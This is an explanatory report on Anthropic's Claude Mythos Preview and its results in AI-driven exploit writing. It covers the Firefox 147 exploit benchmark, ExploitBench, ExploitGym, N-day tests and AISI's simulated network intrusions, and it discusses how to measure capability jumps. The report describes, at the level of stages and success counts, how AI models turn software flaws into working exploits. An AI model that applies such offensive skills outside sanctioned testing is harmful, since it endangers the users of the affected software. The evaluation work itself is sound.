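# Capability jumps, incremental improvement and the complexity cost of larger frontier models

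## What happened with Claude Mythos Preview, and why is it disputed?

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text and can then write text and computer code. The American company Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 as its strongest frontier model (frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). In a security test built around the Firefox web browser, it wrote working attack programs 181 times, compared with twice for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Anthropic withheld the new model from the public, largely because of skills like this one, and people have since disagreed about how significant that result is.

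### The Firefox 147 experiment

The test depends on the difference between finding a flaw in software and using it. A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone make a program do what it should not. An exploit is a working program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Someone who finds a vulnerability can often demonstrate it by crashing the program, and automatic tools can confirm the crash. Writing an exploit is harder because the writer has to control the fault behind the crash, so that the program carries out chosen instructions instead of stopping. This usually takes several steps, all of which have to work.

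In early 2026, Opus 4.6 was good at finding software vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic reported in March that the model had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, during a collaboration with the browser's maker, Mozilla. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic's researchers then gave the model the vulnerabilities they had submitted to Mozilla and asked it to write exploits. To count as a success, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target machine, as a real attacker would. The researchers ran the test several hundred times from different starting points, spent about $4,000 on model usage, and got two working exploits.

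For Mythos Preview, Anthropic turned this exercise into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule for comparing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, describes the procedure. The model received crashes in 50 categories that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. There were five trials per category, 250 in all, and each trial named one category as the place to start. The model had to copy a secret file to another directory, which a web page should not be able to do. Full control of the program scored 1, partial control 0.5 and no progress 0. Mozilla had by then fixed these flaws in Firefox 148.

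*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of its security testing, reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more. Across the 250 trials, that is 72.4% for working exploits alone and 84.0% with the partial ones included. *Firefox 147*, a web page that summarises the system card's charts, gives the same two percentages.

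The March and April runs were similar enough to compare, since both used a test program that imitates the part of Firefox that handles web pages. Opus 4.6 also scored 0.8% on the formal benchmark, or two successes in 250, so the comparison does not depend on the vague figure of "several hundred" given in March. Anthropic does not say whether it reran Opus 4.6 for the benchmark, but this seems likely because the chart also grades the model on partial control, which the March post did not report.

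The March run and the benchmark still differed in some ways. The March researchers asked for an exploit focused on each flaw, while the benchmark made choosing among the flaws part of the task. Anthropic also gave a cost for the March run but none in its description of the benchmark, so the two models may have had different token budgets. A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write on one attempt, and so how much computing it uses. These differences are unlikely to explain most of a gap this wide, but nobody outside the company can rule out that they explain some of it.

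The 181 successes came in a test program that lacked Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, and other layers of defence. In March Anthropic called the two Opus exploits "crude" for this reason, and the same limit applies to Mythos Preview's exploits. None of these exploits could have taken over the computer of someone using the ordinary browser on its own.

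The figure of 181 counts successful trials, not different flaws. Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever category of crash the model had started from, so the researchers ran a second version of the test without the crashes from those two bugs. The table gives the share of trials in each version, as reported in *Firefox 147*.

| Model | Full control, all bugs | Full or partial control, all bugs | Full control, two bugs removed | Full or partial control, two bugs removed |
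|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

Without its two favourite bugs, Mythos Preview went from full control in nearly three trials out of four to full control in fewer than one in twenty. That is a steep fall, and critics of the announcement have made much of it. But the model still reached at least partial control in 85.2% of trials, against 7.6% for Opus 4.6, so the two bugs do not account for the whole difference between the models. (The odd result is that of Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model, which did better with the bugs removed. From reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers guess that Sonnet had been spotting the same promising pair, failing to exploit them, and neglecting the rest.)

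The size of the gain depends heavily on which outcomes one counts. With all the bugs present, Mythos Preview gained full control about 90 times as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6 (181 successes to two). If partial control also counts, it succeeded between five and six times as often. In a less-noticed comparison, Anthropic reports that across the two versions of the test, Mythos Preview could turn four distinct bugs into full control, while Opus 4.6 could do so with only one, and unreliably. The 90-fold gain therefore came mostly from exploiting a small number of flaws more dependably. That matters a great deal to attackers and defenders, but it does not mean the model can break 90 times as many things.

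### How Anthropic trained the model

A language model computes its output from its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. A model's size usually means the number of parameters it has. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. The training software compares each prediction with what actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. Over a vast number of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else that helps with prediction.

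Later stages shape what the model does with this knowledge. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts it towards what scored well. A typical task might be to repair a faulty program, with automatic tests to check the repair. Programming suits this kind of training because a computer can check many of the answers.

Anthropic describes how it made Mythos Preview only in outline. The pretraining data combined public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Substantial further training followed, including reinforcement learning. Anthropic gives no quantities, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a bigger model, more or better data, or the later training.

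Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company did not explicitly train the model to have these security skills, and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible, because much of the work of writing an exploit is reading unfamiliar code closely, guessing how it behaves, trying something and correcting the attempt. A model practises all of these in ordinary programming. But the claim that the training was not explicit would still hold if the programming tasks included a good deal of material that resembles security work, as long as no one set out to teach it. Only Anthropic can check whether they did.

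### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began using an early version of the model internally on 24 February 2026, and its staff found that it could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. This skill can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it, which Anthropic gave as its main reason for not releasing the model generally. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models, did not require the restriction. In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz called the model the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had initially kept from public use altogether.

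Anthropic instead gave access to a group of organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous outputs.

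The restricted release added to the dispute. Anthropic, which sells AI models, was announcing that its newest one was too capable to sell to everyone, and at first only the partners and some invited testers, including government bodies, could examine it. Most people who wanted to judge the Firefox result had to rely on Anthropic's own documents. Anthropic was fairly candid in those documents about the missing sandbox and the two bugs, and much of the criticism draws on them.

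### How large is it?

Anthropic has not published a parameter count for Mythos Preview. The most direct evidence of its size comes from draft blog posts that Anthropic accidentally left in a public database, which Fortune reported on in March 2026. The drafts described an unreleased model as larger than the company's Opus models. The Financial Times later reported industry estimates of roughly 8 trillion parameters for Mythos and 5 trillion for Fable 5, a later relative. These outside estimates could be far off.

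Prices are weaker evidence. After the usage credits, Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). The Decoder lists Claude Opus 4.8, a successor to Opus 4.6, at a fifth of those prices, $5 and $25. Larger models generally need more computing per token, so the difference fits the leaked description, but prices also depend on hardware scarcity and what customers will pay.

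The price changed quickly with Anthropic's next models. On 9 June 2026, the company released Claude Mythos 5, still with restricted access, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards for general use. They cost $10 and $50, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. By 9 November, the current versions cost $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

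### Two questions

The Firefox result could reflect either a large or a modest rise in general capability, and there is a decent case for a large one. If nobody trained the model to write exploits, the improvement must have come from something more general, and we would expect it to show up in other demanding work too. Anthropic also describes Mythos Preview as a bigger jump than most of its earlier releases.

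One reading is that the rise in ability was modest. Opus 4.6 reached partial control in about 36 of the 250 trials on top of its two successes, so it often came closer to a working exploit than its success count indicates. A moderately better model might have finished many of those incomplete attempts. On this view, the test happened to be at a difficulty where a little more skill raised the score enormously. If the rise was instead large and general, people in other fields should prepare for similar surprises, but if it was modest, the surprises may be mainly limited to security and other tasks where a small improvement in skill can greatly improve results.

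A larger model's complexity cost is the extra hardware, coordination, points of failure and checking needed to run it, keep it dependable and oversee it. If Mythos Preview was so much better at exploits because of its size, then getting that ability means accepting the complexity cost. If most of the gain came from better data or training, a developer might get it from a smaller and simpler model. The price cut in June makes this more than a theoretical possibility, since customers could buy roughly the same ability for 40% of the price about two months after the announcement. It does not settle the matter, because Anthropic has not disclosed whether Mythos 5 is smaller than Mythos Preview, more efficient to run, or just sold at a lower margin.

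## What counts as a jump rather than an incremental improvement?

At least three ways of expressing the Firefox scores are correct, and each gives a different impression of how much Mythos Preview improved on Claude Opus 4.6. None of them shows whether the improvement was a jump, because that depends on how much improvement people had reason to expect.

### One result on three scales

If each model made 250 attempts, the success rate rose from 0.8% (two successes) to 72.4% (181 successes). That is about 90 times as many successes, or a rise of about 72 percentage points.

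The ratio looks enormous mainly because the starting figure is so close to zero, which also makes the ratio sensitive to small changes in the number of successes. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded once instead of twice, the ratio would have been 181, and with four successes it would have been 45. In either case, the rise in percentage points would have changed by less than one point. But percentage points can understate large changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 0.8% to 10% is only about nine points, but it means going from one success in 125 attempts to one in ten.

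Log-odds are a compromise between the two. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are zero at a success rate of 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Opus 4.6 had 2 successes and 248 failures, so its odds were 1 to 124 and its log-odds were about −4.8. Mythos Preview had 181 successes and 69 failures, so its odds were about 2.6 to 1 and its log-odds were about 1.0. That rise of 5.8 is about the same as going from a success rate of 5% to 95%.

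This scale is symmetric, so going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 1% to 10%. A score of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so we cannot calculate a rise in full control for the version of the test without the two favourite bugs, where Opus 4.6 scored about 0%. The other outcomes compare as follows.

| Outcome counted | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
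|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control, all bugs | 0.8% | 72.4% | 90 | 72 | 5.8 |
| Full or partial control, all bugs | 15.2% | 84.0% | 5.5 | 69 | 3.4 |
| Full or partial control, two bugs removed | 7.6% | 85.2% | 11 | 78 | 4.2 |

The first row shows the biggest improvement when measured by ratio or log-odds, but the last row does when measured in percentage points.

### Progress ahead of the trend

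A capability jump is a gain well above what the earlier trend on the same measure predicted. The usual way to size a jump is by how much sooner the result arrived than the trend implied. This approach owes much to AI Impacts, a research group that collected historical cases of sudden technological progress to judge how likely AI was to produce them. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted. It counts a discontinuity of ten years or more as moderate and one of a hundred years or more as large.

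AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the five years keeps a long gap between measurements from looking like a jump.

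The hard part of identifying a jump is deciding what the old trend was. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, was far larger than any ship before it. AI Impacts lacked a long record for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. If the size of those warships grew exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. If it followed a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential one, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size. AI Impacts therefore also asked its researchers to judge whether each case was a clear departure from a well-established trend, and called the cases that were "robust".

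Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence of progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

Large jumps happen, though it is hard to say how often. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that produced robust discontinuities of more than a century of progress, but it had picked trends that looked likely to contain them. Its two AI cases were the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, and neither reached ten years. Ten years is a very demanding threshold in a field that changes this quickly, so people who study AI progress usually count in months.

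Calling Mythos Preview's Firefox result a jump in the strict sense would require another measure with a longer history. AI Impacts only assesses results that have at least two earlier data points, the minimum for a trend. Before Mythos Preview, the best Firefox score was Opus 4.6's two successes, and nobody has published a comparable earlier record.

### How a capability index works

A capability index is one score estimated from many benchmarks. It is useful because a single benchmark can rarely track several years of progress. If the test is hard, old models score near zero, and if it is easy, new models score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked benchmarks using models that were tested on more than one of them. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

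Each model gets an ability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly the score changes around that point. The log-odds of the expected score are a × (C − D), so every extra point of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on a given benchmark.

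A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties together by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula uses only differences between the values, so the numbers on the scale are a convention. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

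To see how the curve affects a gain in ability, suppose a model's ability rises from 150 to 160 and it is tested on three benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.2.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Score at 150 | Score at 160 | Ratio of scores | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 135 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 1.04 | 2 |
| Medium | 155 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 2.7 | 2 |
| Hard | 175 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 7 | 2 |

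The same improvement adds about 4 percentage points on the easy test, 46 on the medium one and 4 on the hard one. Someone who saw only the medium result would think the model had changed dramatically, but might not notice any change from the easy result alone. On the hard test, the 4-point increase could be reported as a sevenfold gain.

Slopes also vary between real benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

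This is why we cannot infer from a rise of 5.8 in log-odds how much more able Mythos Preview is. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that rise would require a gain of about 28 points of ability, more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. If the benchmark were five times as steep, between five and six points would be enough. The Firefox scores cover only three models, far too few to estimate the slope.

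An index provides the long record that the Firefox test lacks. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, so a new model 0.2 units above the trend line would be a little over four months ahead. The answer again depends on which period is used as the trend. Ho and colleagues found that the annual rise increased from about 0.35 units to 0.69 around April 2024. The same 0.2 units would be nearly seven months at the slower rate and about three and a half at the faster one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of security benchmarks.

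That bend is an acceleration, which makes the trend line steeper, whereas a jump puts one model above the line. The two are hard to tell apart after only one new model, because the first result of a faster trend looks just like a jump. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting accelerations on artificial data. It usually caught a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but on average it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where the rate had not changed.

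### How a time horizon works

The other common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in 2025.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so that one very slow attempt counts for less. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts its success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human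 time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

The formula in METR (2026) is nearly the same as the one for the index, with the logarithm of the human time in place of the difficulty and the logarithm of the time horizon in place of the ability. A model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1 should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. If its successor has an eight-hour horizon and the same slope, those figures become 89%, 67% and 33%. The horizon has doubled, but the success rate on any given task has risen by at most 17 percentage points.

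The horizon describes how hard the tasks are. People often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone, but models are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies between tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

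The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter.

### What the measures hide

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the achievable maximum that it no longer separates them. That maximum can be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. For one benchmark of 898 software vulnerabilities, Epoch AI assumed that a perfect model would succeed on about 65%, after the benchmark's developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allowed the required result. Once models score near the maximum, even a large gain in ability would barely raise the score.

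Time horizons have the same problem once models can do nearly all the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

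Even before saturation, the choice of tasks can change the result substantially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* update (January 2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. When METR later excluded publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7.

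A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. One slope has to fit the whole range of task lengths, so a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and extend it towards longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve drops more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

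These problems matter more because data are scarce. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the frontier moved from one hour to four during 2025, and that METR's original set had just 14 tasks in that range. The January update had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The individual horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. That makes jumps harder to identify, because a jump is a claim about one model's distance from the trend. The trend's shape is also uncertain, since *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that exponential and faster-than-exponential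 growth fit the data equally well.

The unit of an index also has no natural meaning, which is a further problem. Epoch AI's *FAQ* suggests that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis disputes this in his 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating at any temperature, but the distance between two models on the ECI depends on assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis accepts that this would leave the broad picture much the same, and is more worried that benchmark developers keep designing tests around the current models. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are also strengths of the newer models,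 so part of the apparent acceleration that year may come from the tests.

Lewis shows that hours give odd results too, although they look like a more natural unit. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If every minute represents the same amount of ability, the step between these two releases was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The step was only 1.3 doublings, however, if it is doublings that represent equal amounts of ability. One doubling was worth roughly 5 points when Epoch AI launched the ECI, so the same step would be six or seven points.

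Counting in months avoids part of this trouble, because a month means the same thing on every measure. But it still requires extending the old trend beyond the data, and a trend that looks straight on one scale will curve on another. The choice of scale should make only a modest difference for a model a few months ahead, but it can matter much more when the gap is large, as it was with the *Great Eastern*.

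### Jumps and practical thresholds

A practical threshold is the level of ability at which a model becomes useful, or dangerous, for a particular purpose. Steady progress can cross one without any jump. METR's note on limits gives the example of work where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, which may need a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. Imagine a model whose log-odds on such a task improve by exactly one unit a year, from 90% to 96% and then to 98.5%. An employer who had no use for the first two versions might adopt the third at once. The employer's decision would be sudden, but the improvement behind it would be no faster than the year before. (Much of the debate over emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear abruptly as models grow, turns on a similar distinction.)

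Exploits are different because the person asking for one can often try again. A working exploit takes 125 attempts on average at a success rate of 0.8%, and fewer than two at 72.4%. Whether 125 attempts are too many depends on what each one costs and what the exploit is worth, so the threshold for a well-funded attacker could be far below 72%. A model exactly on trend might cross that threshold. A jump can also happen without crossing such a threshold, and the Firefox exploits may be an example because the test left out the browser's sandbox.

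Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview therefore did not depend on the model being a jump in capability. The model could be dangerous enough to restrict even if it was right on trend, and being years ahead would not alone prove that it was dangerous.

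## How large was the gain in security tasks?

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. The evidence for the two skills is very different. Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models on several difficult benchmarks for exploit writing. No comparable public benchmark exists for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The evidence there is mostly counts of flaws found in real software, which also rise when people search harder.

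### How far ahead of the trend?

The broadest estimate for exploit writing comes from the Cyber-ECI, a capability index that combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

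In February, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). At that rate, seven months is about one and a half doublings, so a model seven months ahead could handle tasks nearly three times as long as expected.

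The interval is wide enough that Mythos Preview could be no further ahead than GPT-5.5 was, or could represent a jump of more than a year's progress. Much of the estimated lead comes from four benchmarks on which Mythos Preview did especially well, while several of the others were already close to saturated. Epoch AI also had to combine scores from benchmarks that mostly count a single attempt with scores from a few that allow 8, 12 or 16.

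### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. The models received the patch that fixed each flaw, so they did not have to find the flaw themselves. They had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt (a turn is one round of thinking followed by one action).

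Lee and Brumley left V8's standard defences on, including its internal sandbox, which made the test harder in that respect than the Firefox 147 experiment. But the test covered only one part of the browser, and full success was roughly equivalent to taking over a single browser tab.

The scoring software also recorded how far each model got. For the main version of the test, the table shows the number of flaws on which a model's best attempt reached each stage.

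| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

All three models could reach the faulty code, which mostly required reading the patch. The gap between them grew at almost every later stage, and only Mythos Preview finished.

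This is why summaries of the same benchmark can sound so different. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview's average score was less than twice GPT-5.5's, at 9.90 out of 16 compared with 5.51. It also reports that Mythos Preview fully succeeded on about ten times as many flaws, 21 compared with two.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the figure of 21 combines two versions of the test. Mythos Preview fully succeeded on 18 flaws in the main version and 16 in a second version, where the software reminded models how many turns remained and encouraged them not to stop early. GPT-5.5 had no full successes in either version. It had one in Lee and Brumley's paper and two on the public leaderboard, but only when it ran inside OpenAI's own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

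Each model had the same number of turns, but the cost per attempt differed. In the main version, an average attempt cost $204 with Mythos Preview, $51 with GPT-5.5 and $30 with Opus 4.7, so a fixed budget would cover four attempts with GPT-5.5 for each one with Mythos Preview. The extra attempts would narrow the gap only if GPT-5.5 sometimes succeeded, and it did not finish in any of its 123 attempts at that version.

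### ExploitGym

A much larger test produced a smaller lead. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 known flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine). Each model started with an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into a working exploit. Another AI model then checked whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

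Wang and colleagues switched off the standard defences for the main test, then turned them back on and repeated the tasks each model had solved.

| Model | Exploits using the intended flaw | Exploits using any flaw | Intended flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

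Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6, a much smaller gap than the 90-fold difference on Firefox. It succeeded about three times as often as GPT-5.4, the best earlier model at this task. Comparing Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's previous models therefore overstates the advance for the field as a whole.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depended on the measure. It had about 30% more successes with the intended flaw and only 8% more with any flaw, but more than twice as many with the defences back on, the condition closest to what an attacker would face. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12, or 8 to 3 with the defences on. Mythos Preview also solved 56 flaws that no other developer's model did, and GPT-5.5 solved 26, so neither solved everything the other did.

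The two-hour limit probably hid part of the improvement over Opus 4.6. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after the second hour.

Low scores did not always mean a lack of skill. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and its records show that it often gave up early after deciding a flaw could not be exploited. Some of those judgements may have been right, since roughly a third of the flaws probably cannot be fully exploited.

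Both benchmarks came mainly from university researchers, but Anthropic was closely involved in testing its own models. It ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. It also ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. Only a Claude model judged their exploits there, while two judges from different companies checked most of the other models' exploits. Mythos Preview also received an extra file of instructions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one set of instructions may suit some models better than others. These differences in testing are unlikely to explain the gap between 15 successes and 157, but they could affect a comparison as close as 157 to 120.

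### Recently patched flaws

Anthropic ran a further test in June, which addresses one weakness of the Firefox 147 experiment, its dependence on two bugs. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave models 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, and counted how many different flaws each model could exploit. (An N-day is a flaw that is already public, although many users may not have installed the fix.)

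| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: triggered the flaw, out of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: wrote a working exploit | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: triggered the flaw, out of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: gained full control | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 triggered only three fewer flaws in each case. It fell much further behind at turning crashes into exploits, although Xiao and colleagues say it came close to full control of Windows in several attempts. The older Opus 4.6 wrote one Firefox exploit. An eightfold gain in the number of exploitable flaws is probably a better guide to the improvement than the earlier 90-fold gain in successful trials.

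The Firefox part used the JavaScript engine on its own, so these exploits would not have defeated the full browser either. Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits were more practical. They gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine and cost about $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each. The model worked without the Windows source code, which Microsoft does not publish.

The size of the gain in Anthropic's other new result depends on whether it is measured in dollars or in months of progress. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. In simulation, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Anthropic says the amount had been doubling every 0.7 months across its models since Opus 4.5, and at that rate a 75% gain takes less than a month. With only 12 contracts, one or two valuable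 ones can also decide the ranking.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI is a useful check on these results because it ran its own tests and does not sell models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task. The first is capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI described this as continued improvement and used the word "significant" only for the second kind of task.

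The second kind was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model. As on ExploitBench, the models differed modestly in partial progress and much more in how often they finished.

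Real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no human defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with network access, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment.

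AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its results.

### Why observers disagreed

In May, AISI published better results for the same model. The first tests had used an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through its development. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

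Much of the argument over whether Mythos Preview was special came from this difference. The early checkpoint had also completed The Last Ones three times in ten, so people who compared it with GPT-5.5 had good reason to call the two models equal. But Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners the stronger version on 7 April. With only ten attempts, a difference of six to three could easily be chance. ExploitBench provides better evidence of a real gap between the April version and GPT-5.5, because the difference there was far too large to be chance.

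Several of the tests that people first used to compare the models were also too easy to separate them, including AISI's own set of shorter tasks. Even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Both models were well above AISI's earlier trend, but the tasks were too short to show how far above it they were or which model was better.

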